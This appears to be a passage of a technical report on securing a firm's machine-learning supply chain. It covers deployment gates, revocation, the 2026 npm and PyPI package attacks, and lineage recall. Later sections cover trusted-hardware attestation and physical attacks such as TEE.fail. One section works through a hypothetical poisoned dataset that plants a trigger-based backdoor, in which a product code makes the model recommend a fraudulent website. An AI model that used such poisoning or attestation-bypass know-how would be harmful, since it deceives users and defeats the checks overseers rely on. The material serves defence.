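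The API server counts rejections by cause, which separates policy refusals from failures to reach the verifier. An on-call engineer needs this distinction because a verifier outage calls for a restart, while a refusal may be a sign of an attack.

### Emergency exceptions

The firm will sometimes have to run a model that fails the rule, for instance to replace a faulty one while the evaluation service is down. Without an official override, someone will switch off the gate for everyone and perhaps forget to switch it back on. Engineers call such an override "break-glass", after the glass over a fire alarm.

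A carelessly designed override lets anyone bypass the deployment rule. ImagePolicyWebhook lets users attach a note to a pod that says "break-glass" and gives a ticket number, but Kubernetes doesn't validate the note. Unless the firm's own service looks up the ticket, any user can invent one. The Kubernetes documentation also warns that users may skip a webhook by setting a label if the webhook uses labels to select its targets. A better method in the same documentation is a condition that skips the check only for users with an explicit `breakglass` permission.

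On Cloud Run, Google's service for running containers, users must give a justification to override the policy. Google Cloud records every override in the audit log, even if the image would have passed without it. Kyverno's PolicyException object exempts particular resources without changing the policy.

The firm should limit each exception to one digest and record the reason, the approver and an expiry time, such as 24 hours. A scheduled job can delete expired exceptions. Each exception should also waive as few checks as possible. If the evaluation service is down, the firm can do without the test report for a day, but it has no reason to accept an unknown signer. Separate policies for the signer, the lineage and the test report make this easier, because the firm can suspend one and keep the others.

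### Revocation and rollback

A signature remains mathematically valid after the firm discovers a fault in the model. To revoke a model, the firm adds the model's digest to the withdrawn list. The rule checks this list for every artifact in the chain, so withdrawing D also blocks each adapter, merged model and image the firm made from it, without anyone having to list them first.

A stolen key is harder to deal with, because once the firm removes the release service's key from the policy, the cluster will refuse everything that key ever signed, including good images that it needs to restart. The firm should therefore re-sign the good images with a new key before removing the old one, and in the meantime accept the old key's signatures only for those images' digests. It can't just trust signatures dated before the theft, because the thief can put any date on a new signature. The 90-day limit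 has the same weakness. A log entry or a signed timestamp from an independent service would establish the date, and Sigstore's policy-controller can require such a timestamp.

The firm will also sometimes want to return to an older version, usually in a hurry after a bad release. The rule allows this if the older image is not on the withdrawn list and its release statement is less than 90 days old. If the only good version has a release statement that is 100 days old, the rule blocks the rollback. The firm can prevent this by keeping one earlier version ready, with a fresh scan, a fresh test report and a new release statement. Infosecurity Magazine recommends drills in which teams revoke keys, roll back models and rebuild from clean data, which would reveal an expired fallback before the firm needed it.

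### Checking what already runs

An admission controller acts on requests to create or change something. If Q has been running for three months when the firm withdraws it, no request occurs and the controller does nothing. Google Cloud says that changes to its service's policy don't apply retroactively to versions already running on Cloud Run.

The firm therefore needs a separate job that lists the digests of all running images, say once a day, and applies the current rule to each. Google Cloud offers this as continuous validation. One of its checks verifies the signatures of images in running pods, but that check is in preview and supports only images in Google's own registry (Google Cloud, *Use the Sigstore signature check*).

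The response should depend on why the image failed. If a scan report is 31 days old, the download service can scan B again while Q keeps running, since shutting down a healthy service over an outdated report would do more harm than good. If Q is on the withdrawn list, the job should alert someone at once and replace Q with the prepared fallback. An image that was never admitted is the most serious finding, because it means somebody has bypassed the gate.

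## When the attestation is valid and the artifact is bad

The firm's gate refuses an image when a record is missing, has the wrong signer or doesn't match the records around it. An attacker who gets hostile code into the build service can avoid all these faults, and so can a supplier who poisons a dataset before the firm approves it. Several attacks on ordinary software packages in 2026 showed how the build-service attack works.

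### The TanStack attack

TanStack is an open-source project that publishes web-development libraries on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. It releases them through an automated GitHub workflow. GitHub gives each run of the workflow a short-lived identity token, which npm accepts as authorization to publish. This arrangement, which npm calls trusted publishing, also produces a provenance record signed through Sigstore. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker used trusted publishing to release 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages. These versions stole passwords and keys from computers that installed them, then used the stolen credentials to infect other packages.

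TanStack's *Postmortem* attributes the attack to a combination of three weaknesses. A workflow that measured proposed changes ran code from outside contributors, and that code could write to the shared cache where build jobs keep downloaded libraries. The attacker put altered files in the cache. About eight hours later, the release workflow loaded them, and the code in them stole the workflow's identity token and published directly to npm.

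According to the project's advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the attacker did not steal an npm password, and nobody modified the release workflow. Verification passed because the signature was genuine and the provenance named the right repository, workflow and branch. The attestation contained no information about whether hostile code had run inside the workflow.

Both workflow runs that released the malware ended in failure, a warning sign outside the attestation. The project's tests had failed, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step. SLSA notes that standard tools for checking provenance ignore a run's outcome, and argues that an alert on releases from failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes. Instead, an outside researcher reported it after about 20 minutes. TanStack considers the failed tests lucky, because a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed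 for hours longer.

### The claim of Build Level 3

npm's built-in provenance reaches only SLSA Build Level 2, which doesn't require a platform to isolate jobs. In the TanStack attack, one job altered the cache of a later one and hostile code reached the signing identity, both of which Level 3 rules out. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) and several other reports claimed that the packages carried valid Level 3 attestations, but SLSA, which defines the levels, rejects that claim.

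SLSA has an interest in defending its top level, but the argument holds, because a platform that allows this plainly fails the written requirements. The mistake is easy to make because a provenance record names the builder but not the level it meets, which the verifier has to know separately. The firm's own records name "isolated GPU jobs" as the builder, but that name doesn't show that the jobs are isolated. An engineer could test this by writing one job that tries to change what the next job loads, and another that tries to read the signing key.

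### The AI packages

The malware spread quickly beyond TanStack. NewMaxx (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*, reports at least 169 affected packages and 373 malicious versions across npm and the Python registry PyPI by 12 May, but warns that counts differ between trackers. The affected packages included Mistral's client libraries and guardrails-ai, a Python package for checking language model output. NewMaxx also attributes an earlier compromise of Lightning, a training framework, to the same group.

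Mistral (2026) found that an affected developer's device was involved and that the attack did not reach its wider infrastructure. The malicious npm versions couldn't run their payload because they referred to a file that didn't exist. But importing the Python version, 2.4.6, on Linux started a background process that collected credentials, so that version is more relevant to a firm whose training jobs run on Python.

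According to GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), the repository for that Python project had no commit, tag or release run for version 2.4.6, and the upload bypassed the normal release process. A rule requiring provenance from that process should therefore have blocked the release, though it would have allowed the TanStack packages.

### Do these checks give false assurance?

The newsletter Adventures in Nodeland calls the promise of trusted publishing "a risky illusion", because npm checks who published a package but not whether that person meant to publish it. SC Media's commentary *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* argues that the industry adopted a check on custody and then began to treat it as a check on intent. Its example is keyv, a caching library. On 4 August someone took over the GitHub account behind keyv, pushed malicious code to the main branch and made a release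 whose provenance was valid and accurate.

SLSA treats provenance as evidence of what happened and leaves a separate policy to decide whether that was acceptable. Once hostile code runs inside a trusted workflow, no policy applied to the resulting attestation can repair the damage. SLSA still defends provenance as a foundation for other checks, and recommends adding isolated builders and records of source review.

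Two more attacks help test these positions. On 1 June an attacker used a Red Hat maintainer's account to publish malicious versions of more than 30 packages from temporary branches, most of which existed for about a minute or less. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) concludes that npm checked the workflow's filename but not its branch. BoostSecurity inferred this from what npm accepted, and published before finishing its investigation. The provenance named the temporary branch, but nobody checked it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that on 9 September an attacker with access to the main branch of the dforge-mcp package rewrote its release workflow and published malware with valid provenance.

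| Attack | What the provenance contained | Requirement that would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's Python package | apparently no record from the normal release process | provenance from that process |
| Red Hat | right repository, temporary branch | main branch only |
| TanStack | right repository, workflow and branch | a run that ended successfully |
| keyv | right repository and branch, attacker's commit | review by a second person |
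| dforge-mcp | right repository and branch, attacker's commit | review by a second person |

A gate that only checks whether valid provenance exists would have admitted four of these five, so the critics are right about the check as most people perform it. The firm's rule would also have stopped the Red Hat packages, because it requires the main branch, but it would still have admitted the other three. SLSA's preferred remedy, a level 3 builder, applies only to the TanStack attack. Requiring one would also have been awkward for users, because they would have had to reject every release that had only npm's built-in provenance, including the good ones. Review by a second person addresses the attacks in the last two rows, but a project with one maintainer can't do it.

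Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports that npm used to recognise a repository by its name alone. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could register the old name and publish with valid provenance. GitHub has shipped fixes, and nobody knows whether an attacker exploited the flaw. The firm's rule should include GitHub's permanent numeric ID for the repository, because a rule that listed only the old name would have accepted the stranger's release.

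### Protecting the fine-tuning job

Suppose the firm's build service keeps a shared cache of Python libraries and automatically tests each code change the contractor proposes. A malicious change leaves an altered library in the cache. The next training job loads the library, which modifies A just before the service computes the digest. The record for A correctly lists B, P, the code commit, the training image and the builder, so the gate admits the modified A.

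The easiest fix is to stop test jobs from writing to any cache that a training job reads. TanStack went further and disabled its package and GitHub caches, as heise's *After cyberattacks* reports. The firm could also stop caching libraries, which are quick to download, and cache only B.

A hermetic build, which has no network access and uses only inputs hashed in advance, removes the problem more thoroughly. The training job would load libraries only from the training image, so an attacker would have to alter that image and so change its digest. The job that builds the image needs the same protection, because otherwise a bad library could enter there and the firm might approve the new digest.

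Signing should happen on a different machine from training. The training job writes the artifact to storage, and a separate service hashes and signs it, so hostile code in the job can't take a key or token and sign other files in the firm's name. That code can still alter the artifact before the signing service receives it, but the damage is limited to what that job produces. The signing service can also refuse the output of any job that failed.

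SLSA recommends rebuilders, independent parties that build the same source on their own systems, because a poisoned cache on one system doesn't affect another. The firm could use a second builder for the training image, and for merging and quantizing if that job reliably produces the same bytes. It can't check A this way, because training runs rarely give identical results even when nobody has tampered with them. A second builder also doesn't protect against a malicious commit, since both builders would run it.

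To guard against malicious commits, the firm can use the Source Track in SLSA 1.2, which defines records of how a commit was made, including who reviewed it and whether branch protection was active. The gate could require proof that an engineer at the firm, and not just the contractor, approved commit 7b3e.... A tired reviewer can still approve a bad change, but the attacker would need to deceive a second person or take over a second account. Changes to the release workflow should raise an immediate alert. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in the dforge-mcp attack, the attacker changed what triggered the workflow 14 minutes before rewriting it to publish.

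The firm can also wait before it adopts a new library version. *TanStack weighs invitation-only pull requests after supply chain attack* reports that TanStack's repository now does this, on the theory that someone usually finds a compromised package within the waiting period. A seven-day wait would have kept out the TanStack malware, which researchers reported in 20 minutes; the dforge-mcp version, which was the latest release for about 36 minutes; and Mistral's Python package, which PyPI offered for a few hours. Urgent security fixes would need an exception. Waiting a week would do much less for B, because a backdoor in a model can go unnoticed for far longer.

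If an attack succeeds anyway, a transparency log helps establish its extent. npm deleted the malicious Red Hat versions, but BoostSecurity could still find their builds and branch names in Sigstore's log. Because the firm signs with its own key and has no public log, it should keep its own append-only store. If it discovers an altered cache, it can list everything the build service signed between the alteration and the repair. A log of releases doesn't show who installed them. Mistral tells its users to search their lockfiles, container images and package caches for the bad release. The firm's bill of materials for each image would make that search quicker.

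### Truthful records of a poisoned model

Now suppose the build service is sound and the contractor is honest, but the supplier of D has added 50 harmful records to the 52,000. These records train the model to recommend a fraudulent website whenever a customer mentions a particular product code. The firm approves D, and every later job records its work correctly.

Checking digests does not reveal the problem, because 5a1e... is the digest of the poisoned dataset and the firm has never had a clean copy to compare it with. For the same reason, it would not reveal a backdoor that was in B before its publisher signed it. Trusted hardware would not help either, since it would run the same training on the same bad records.

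Reading a sample of the data helps a little. If a reviewer reads 500 of the 52,000 records, chosen at random, the chance that the sample contains none of the 50 harmful ones is about (1 − 500/52,000)^50, or 62%. A reviewer who sees one might still mistake it for an ordinary support answer.

### Recalling a dataset

Lineage becomes useful once somebody discovers the poisoning, perhaps because a customer reports the website. The firm then needs to find everything it made from D. Each provenance record points from an output back to its inputs, so the search has to run the other way, over a store that holds every record:

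```
affected = { D 5a1e... }
repeat:
  for every record in the store:
    if any of its inputs is in affected:
      add its output to affected
until a full pass adds nothing new
```

Suppose the firm has since reused Q to write new training records, and has trained two more adapters. The search would give these results:

| Job | Inputs | Output | Affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocess | D 5a1e... | P 83bc... | yes |
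| Draw a test set from D | D 5a1e... | T 0b6f... | yes |
| Train | B 41d0..., P 83bc... | A c7e8... | yes, through P |
| Merge and quantize | B 41d0..., A c7e8... | Q 9f2c... | yes, through A |
| Package | Q 9f2c..., serving software 77d3... | I 6d47... | yes, through Q |
| Write new records with Q | Q 9f2c..., prompts 3d18... | S b2a4... | yes, through Q |
| Train a second adapter | B 41d0..., S b2a4... | A2 6e90... | yes, through S |
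| Train a third adapter | B 41d0..., sales records f7c1... | A3 18dd... | no |
| Test the third adapter | A3 18dd..., T 0b6f... | report 95ea... | yes, through T |

An engineer working from memory would probably list A, Q and I, but might miss A2 because it wasn't trained on D directly. The harmful behaviour may not have passed into the records that Q wrote, so A2 isn't certain to be affected, but the firm should withdraw it until someone has checked.

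The third adapter can stay in service, but its test report came from a test set drawn from D, so the firm should test it again with other questions. The deployment rule as written wouldn't catch this because it follows the image's lineage, which doesn't include test reports. The firm should add a check that the test set named in the report isn't on the withdrawn list.

The search can only follow recorded links. If an engineer copied part of D into another dataset by hand, no lineage entry connects the two, and the new dataset has a different digest. If the firm has hashed records individually, it can search its other datasets for the digests of the 50 harmful records, but this finds only exact copies. Models that other companies built from Q can be found only if those companies also keep lineage and the firm tells them which digest to look for.

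The firm also needs a model to run in the meantime. Its prepared fallback is an earlier version of the same model, which it may well have trained on the same D. If so, the recall covers the fallback too. At least one fallback should therefore use different data, even if it performs somewhat worse. If the publisher recalls B instead, the search returns everything in the table except P and T, because the firm can't assume that its own fine-tuning removed a backdoor. Only a model with a different base would then be unaffected.

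When the firm sees a fault but doesn't know its source, it can use the same records to narrow the search. If services built on A and A2 recommend the website and the one built on A3 never does, D is a more likely source than B, which all three share. This evidence is weak until someone has tried the product code on A3, because users of that service may never have mentioned the code.

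## Attesting the machines that train the model

The firm's protections for its build service depend on the firm running the machines. Suppose the firm has no suitable GPUs, so the contractor trains A on its own servers. An administrator there can alter the training code while it runs, replace P in memory after the job has hashed it, or copy the signing key and write the provenance record by hand. The firm would still receive valid signatures in each case.

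Some processors can shield a running job from the machine's operator and sign a report about the code the job started with. The firm can check this report remotely before sending any data.

### Memory that the operator can't read

On an ordinary server, whoever administers the operating system can read and change every program's memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of memory where the processor blocks this access. Many processors also encrypt the region's contents before they reach the memory chips, as Sakurai explains in *TEE Anchor* (2026). In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), Schneier describes the result as a separation of roles in which a cloud provider runs the chip, the manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data.

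Intel's SGX protects individual processes, while Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The firm can move an existing training job into such a confidential virtual machine with few changes. But the protected region then contains an entire operating system, and an attacker could exploit a flaw anywhere in it.

Training mostly runs on GPUs, which lie outside the main processor's protection. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs therefore have a confidential mode, in which the GPU and the virtual machine encrypt the data passing between them. The GPU also signs a report about itself, so the firm has two reports to check.

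This encryption slows some jobs much more than others. Chugh, in a personal blog post, cites a benchmark in which the overhead was below 7% for text generation, where the GPU does a lot of computing on very little input. Training that splits the data among several GPUs slows down far more, because the GPUs exchange gradients (the corrections to the weights) at every step. This should matter less for A, because an adapter has few weights to correct and B is small enough to fit on one large GPU.

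Public performance measurements are scarce. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI workloads in confidential virtual machines, found only one paper that analysed several NVIDIA Hopper GPUs working together, and that paper used emulated drivers. NVIDIA claimed "nearly identical throughput" for the newer Blackwell generation but did not publish the underlying figures.

### Remote attestation step by step

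The contractor could simply claim to use a TEE. In the talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, the speaker imagines asking an untrusted colleague to run a job in a TEE and hearing that it's done. The colleague could be lying about that too. Remote attestation gets the answer from the hardware:

1. The firm builds a virtual machine image for the training job and calculates the digest that a correct start would produce, 52aa... This is the reference value.
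2. The contractor's server starts the image. The processor hashes the initial contents of the protected memory and keeps the resulting digest, the measurement, where the contractor's software can't change it.
3. The firm sends a challenge, which is a fresh random number.
4. The virtual machine creates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory. It then asks the processor for a report and supplies a hash of the challenge and the public key.
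5. The processor adds the measurement and details of its own firmware and settings. It signs the report with an attestation key, which it derives from a secret inside the chip.
6. The firm checks the signature and follows the certificates back to the manufacturer's root certificate, to confirm that a genuine chip signed the report.
7. The firm compares the measurement with 52aa..., recomputes the hash and checks that the firmware is recent enough.
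8. If everything matches, the firm encrypts P so that only the holder of the virtual machine's private key can read it, and sends it.

With digests shortened, the report comes to something like this:

```
measurement:       52aa...
supplied data:     hash of the challenge and the public key
platform version:  firmware and security updates
platform flags:    which protections are active
chip identifier:   e3f0...
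signature:         by the processor's attestation key
```

Without the challenge, the contractor could replay a report from last month, when the server was still running the right image. The public key prevents the contractor from forwarding a genuine report from one machine and doing the training on another, because the other machine couldn't decrypt P.

On AMD's processors, the attestation report is about 1 KB and can include 64 bytes of data supplied by the virtual machine, enough for one SHA-512 digest. According to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), the virtual machine requests the report over an encrypted channel that the host's software can't read or modify. The report also shows whether specific protections are active, so a verifier can distinguish a machine that has applied a fix from one that only runs newer firmware.

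The measurement covers only the memory at launch, which usually means the firmware and the first part of the operating system. The training script and its Python libraries load later, so the report covers them only if the code in the initial memory checks their digests before running them. The firm could put all these digests in the image, so that any change to a library also changes 52aa...

### A record that the operator can't edit

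When training ends, the virtual machine can sign the provenance record for A with its private key. The report ties this key to an image that the firm chose, so the firm no longer has to rely on the contractor's word for the record.

Attesting the training machines gives the firm much better evidence that the contractor didn't skip passes or use undeclared data. The firm can write the image so that it hashes every input, has no network access and signs a record only after three passes over P. The contractor can't shorten the run or add data without changing the image, which would change the measurement.

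The contractor still controls when the machine runs. It could start the job five times with different random seeds and hand over whichever adapter it prefers, unless the firm fixes the seed. It might also be able to set the wrong time on the virtual machine, so start and finish times must come from a source that the host can't adjust.

The firm also places its trust mainly in the chip's manufacturer and in whoever wrote and reviewed the image, rather than in everyone with administrator access at the contractor.

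A matching measurement shows which program started, but that program may still have faults. An attack like the one on TanStack would succeed if the approved image loaded libraries from a shared cache without checking them. Research systems such as Laminator, PAL*M and EVOLVE extend hardware reports to cover claims about a dataset, a training run or an evaluation.

### Atlas

Each hardware report covers one machine at one moment, but the firm's pipeline has several jobs on machines run by different parties. Spoczynski and colleagues at Intel Labs designed Atlas to join hardware reports and provenance records into one chain.

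In their threat model, the companies that run the machines, the hubs that store models and the producers of data and models may all cheat, and may collude. For the firm, these are the contractor, the hub that hosts B, the publisher of B and the supplier of D. The adversary aims to get a legitimate signature on a tampered artifact. The threat model treats the model's users, the verifiers who check the records, and the transparency services that collect and store them as trusted. If the firm sold Q to a customer, it would become a producer that the customer had no reason to trust.

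The design also assumes that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities. Spoczynski and colleagues exclude physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from side channels such as timing or memory traffic.

They set seven requirements:

| | Requirement | How Atlas addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | verifiers can detect tampering with an artifact | digests of everything that enters or leaves a job |
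| R2 | every change to a model produces an authenticated record | a signed attestation at the end of each operation |
| R3 | verifiers can check the lineage, including skipped or reordered steps | each attestation contains hashes of earlier ones |
| R4 | outsiders can't interfere with a running job, and a compromise can't spread from it | jobs run in TEEs |
| R5 | producers control who can see their data and models | TEEs, plus optional encryption of the output |
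| R6 | the system works with any pipeline | general methods and standard interfaces |
| R7 | the cost in computing and storage stays low | caching, batches and linked logs |

A program called the attestation client runs beside each job. When training starts, the client hashes B and P and has them verified. It checks the TEE before the job begins, then records the settings and the changes to the weights as training proceeds. At the end it signs a transformation attestation with a key that the TEE generated. For A, the attestation would contain roughly this:

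```
inputs:           B 41d0..., P 83bc...
earlier records:  attestation for P, hash a61f...
environment:      hardware report, measurement 52aa...
operation:        settings, changes to the weights
output:           A c7e8...
signed by:        key generated in the TEE
```

The client links the chain through the `earlier records` line, where it includes the hash of the transformation attestation behind each input. If B's publisher also used Atlas, the record for Q would contain hashes for both of its parents. This suits merged models better than Sharif's draft does, but as in that draft, reissuing the record for P breaks the link from A. A verifier could still connect the two through the digest of P itself.

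The attestations go into a transparency log, which also holds what Spoczynski and colleagues call golden values, the reference values for artifacts and system components. The log is an append-only Merkle tree, like the logs that hold signatures. An operator can give each pipeline its own tree and include the root of the earlier pipeline's tree in the root of the next pipeline's tree. A verifier who follows a model over several years then has less of each tree to search, but the operator has more trees to maintain.

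Verification has three stages, and it happens each time a job takes in an artifact. Suppose the training job is about to load P:

1. The verification service checks that the expected party signed the record and that P matches its reference value. A swapped file with the digest e219... would fail here.
2. It examines the record of the preprocessing job and the hardware report behind it. If somebody had run the job with an altered image, the measurement would differ.
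3. It follows the chain back from P as far as the verifier's policy requires. A policy that stopped at P would miss an unapproved D.

The gate in the firm's existing pipeline would also detect the swapped file, but only after the contractor had trained on it, so checking at every step avoids a wasted training run.

The prototype uses Kubeflow, an open-source system for running machine-learning pipelines on Kubernetes. A companion container watches each job and writes the records as C2PA manifests. Spoczynski and colleagues wrote a library of about 2,300 lines for this because existing C2PA tools supported models poorly. A separate service fetches the hardware reports from Intel TDX. The log is a modified version of Rekor that accepts a record only if its signature and measurements are valid. To keep the implementation simple, the prototype also runs the verification service in the companion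 container. A real deployment should run it elsewhere, since the verifier is supposed to be independent of the company whose machines it checks.

### What the Atlas tests show

Spoczynski and colleagues tried the prototype on two fine-tuning jobs. The first adapted BERT, a small language model by current standards, and the second adapted BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. The second job ran on Intel Xeon processors and used versions of the reranker built on base models of about 2 billion parameters.

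The first version of the paper reports a training overhead below 8% in all test cases. In the BERT job, most of it came from generating the records. Verification time grew in proportion to the size of the model, but caching and parallel checks reduced it by up to half. Spoczynski and colleagues call these results preliminary and plan fuller benchmarks. They also cite earlier work that fine-tuned models such as Llama 2 in SGX and TDX with an overhead below 10%, so the overhead looks acceptable for a job like the firm's. But B is four times the size of the larger models in these tests, and neither case study establishes the overhead on a confidential GPU.

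Spoczynski and colleagues argue that the system is secure, but they didn't test it against attacks. They claim too much when they expect the log to reveal undeclared dependencies, because it contains only what the clients submit. A dataset that reached the job by a route the client didn't watch would leave no entry.

Atlas leaves two large technical problems open. It protects transfers between the processor and a GPU, but fully protecting the computation on the GPU would require confidential GPUs, which the paper describes as an emerging technology. Training across many machines would also require a protocol for the machines to attest to one another and keep their records consistent. The firm could avoid that problem by training A on a single server. The publisher of B almost certainly couldn't, so hardware reports are likely to cover the adapter long before they cover the base model.

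### Keeping the weights locked

Hardware reports also allow a stricter deployment gate. Someone who controls a server can bypass the cluster's checks and start Q by hand. If the firm stores Q encrypted and keeps the key elsewhere, that person cannot read Q. A service called a key broker releases the key only to a machine whose report matches the policy.

Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open specification that hasn't reached version 1.0, defines such a policy. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, a post of 23 September 2026, gives the example of a company that runs a supplier's model on its own servers, next to its confidential records. The supplier wants only approved software to have access to the weights. For Q, the manifest might contain:

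```
weights:              Q 9f2c...
accepted images:      serving image, measurement b80d...
required evidence:    processor report, GPU report
renewal:              every 24 hours
signed by:            builder and custodian
```

The builder is the party that made the model, and the custodian runs the key broker. When a server wants to start Q, the broker sends it a single-use challenge. The server returns its reports with a temporary public key, which the reports cover. If the evidence satisfies the manifest, the broker encrypts the model key with that public key. Someone who relays a genuine report from another machine therefore receives a key they can't decrypt.

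The broker must be set up in advance to apply a specific manifest. If it accepted any manifest with valid signatures, an attacker could write and sign one that approved the attacker's own image, then submit it. A deployment rule that accepts any signer has the same flaw.

The Agentic AI Foundation's demonstration tested only the decision logic. It sent the broker one request with an approved measurement and one with a changed measurement. The broker released the key for the first and refused the second because its measurement wasn't on the approved list. Both requests used artificial evidence and a placeholder key, with no weights and no TEE. The software also passed 91 conformance tests, but these were the project's own and didn't cover the cryptographic checks on GPU reports.

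WCM also requires the server to renew its authorization at set intervals. If the authorization lapses, the server must stop answering requests and erase its key. This would let the firm withdraw a model that is already running, which an admission controller can't do. With a 24-hour interval, a withdrawn Q could run for up to a day longer. A shorter interval would stop Q sooner, but a broker outage would also shut down healthy services sooner. According to the post, a change of status in a Python program doesn't prove that the key has been erased from memory.

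An approved image can still leak the weights if it contains a function that exports them. Encryption also doesn't prevent an impostor from answering in Q's place, because an attacker can run their own model without a key from the broker. The firm could prevent this by having the broker release the service's credential, which identifies it to callers, only under the same conditions as the model key.

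*TrustMee* (2026) lists Trustee, a set of attestation and secret-delivery components from the open-source project Confidential Containers, so the firm needn't write its own broker. Companies such as Tinfoil already run large models on suitable hardware. Tinfoil combines TDX with NVIDIA's confidential mode and uses ordinary serving software inside the virtual machine. It spent a year measuring the overhead with partners, including Meta for serving Llama and Workshop Labs for further training of Kimi K2-Thinking, a large open-weight model. These speed measurements are good evidence that confidential machines can handle real workloads, but they don't test whether a broker refuses the wrong machine.

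### Manufacturers' keys and reference values

A verifier accepts a report because the manufacturer has certified the key that signed it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on Milan, an older generation of AMD's EPYC server processors. The attack extracts the secret from which the chip derives its report-signing keys. Anyone with that secret could sign a report for a machine in any state. The firm can exclude Milan processors from its policy only because researchers published the attack.

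Reference values can fail without any attack on the hardware. If hostile code in the firm's build service alters the training image before the firm calculates 52aa..., the processor will correctly report the altered image, and the comparison will succeed. A second builder for the image would also help here.

Every security update to the image changes its measurement. During an update, the firm has to accept both the old and new values for a while, and it may forget to remove the old one. A dishonest operator could then start the oldest image still accepted, with all its known flaws. The firm should give every reference value an expiry date.

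### Physical attacks

Someone who can open the server can also attack it by placing a device between the processor and its memory. Researchers published several such attacks in 2025. Battering RAM needed about $50 of equipment and worked only on older DDR4 memory, according to SecurityWeek. TEE.fail, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, extended such attacks to DDR5, which current servers use. The Hacker News (2025) puts its cost at under $1,000 and reports that in some cases the researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines.

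TEE.fail affects both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker can also use stolen attestation keys to undermine NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. With such a key, the contractor could train A in ordinary memory, on any data, and still send the firm a report with the measurement 52aa...

Both manufacturers replied on 28 October 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD takes the same view of SEV-SNP and says it plans no mitigation. An article on Wombatech (2025) quotes the security veteran Moore, who found this surprising because physical access is "the entire point". The article also lists more than a dozen organisations whose assurances to users it describes as confusing, misleading or false. Moore's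 objection fits the firm's case well because the contractor it wants to check owns the server, although the manufacturers did state the limit in advance.

Sakurai traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the way current processors encrypt memory, which only new hardware can change, not a software update. Intel's older SGX for personal computers resisted this class of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how manufacturers moved from protecting small areas on PCs to protecting whole virtual machines on servers. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

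The practical defence is to choose who houses the machine. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends a third party with no reason to cheat either side, and suggests cloud providers as natural candidates because they tightly control access to their data centres. The contractor could train A on a confidential virtual machine rented from a cloud provider. It would still write and run the job, but would no longer have physical access to the server.

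The firm then has to confirm that the machine really is in the provider's data centre, because an ordinary hardware report doesn't show who manages the machine. The contractor could claim to use the cloud while running the job on a compromised server in its own office. Sakurai compares several ways to close this gap:

| Method | How it ties a machine to an organisation | Works with |
|---|---|---|
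| AMD's VLEK | AMD certifies a signing key for a particular cloud provider | SEV-SNP |
| Intel's POE | the owner signs a certificate for the machine's identifier | SGX and TDX |
| DCEA | the cloud provider certifies a TPM, a separate security component, and links it to the TEE | confidential virtual machines with a TPM on the host |
| TEE Anchor | any organisation signs a certificate for the chip's identifier | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA |

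With TEE Anchor, Sakurai's own design, the firm checks the hardware report as usual, then compares the chip identifier in it with the one in the provider's certificate. A key stolen from the contractor's server won't pass this check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the contractor's chip, which the provider never certified.

The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on TDX and SGX. Sakurai tested Arm's design on an emulator because no production hardware was available. DCEA's TPM steps take 300 to 550 milliseconds. The difference hardly matters before a training run that lasts hours, though Sakurai counts speed as an advantage over DCEA. Support for several manufacturers is a better reason to prefer TEE Anchor, since the firm may change cloud providers.

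Under all four methods, the firm still relies on the provider's physical security. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, so a bribed technician in the data centre could still defeat the check.

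## Attesting properties of data, training and evaluation

If the contractor trains A on a confidential virtual machine, the hardware report identifies the image that started. The firm also wants facts about the work itself, such as whether A really came from B and P. It can get them by having the code in the image measure its own work. The code hashes everything that goes into an operation, carries out the operation, hashes the result and places the digests in the hardware report. Researchers call this property attestation. For the training of A, the report might contain:

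```
measurement:   52aa...
operation:     fine-tuning
inputs:        B 41d0..., P 83bc..., settings 3fe1...
output:        A c7e8...
challenge:     issued for this run
signature:     by the processor's attestation key
```

The firm can rely on these digests if it has read the code behind 52aa...

The technique also works for someone who isn't allowed to see the data. Suppose a customer wants to know how much of the training data is in Spanish, but the firm can't disclose its support records. A TEE can count the languages in P and report "12% Spanish" with the digest 83bc... The report on A lists the same digest among its inputs, so the customer learns that A was trained on data that was 12% Spanish, without seeing P or A.

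A digest hides a large dataset well, but not a short value. If the firm sent only the digest of a test score, anyone could hash all 10,001 possible scores from 0.00 to 100.00 and find the match.

### Laminator

In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) present what they call the first framework for attesting machine-learning properties with trusted hardware. Its purpose is to produce model cards whose entries a reader can check. A short Python script, called a measurer, runs in an Intel SGX enclave (a protected area) and produces one entry of the card, backed by a hardware report. Separate enclaves handle dataset statistics, the training run, test scores and individual answers from the finished model. The scores can cover accuracy, fairness between groups or resistance to inputs altered to cause mistakes.

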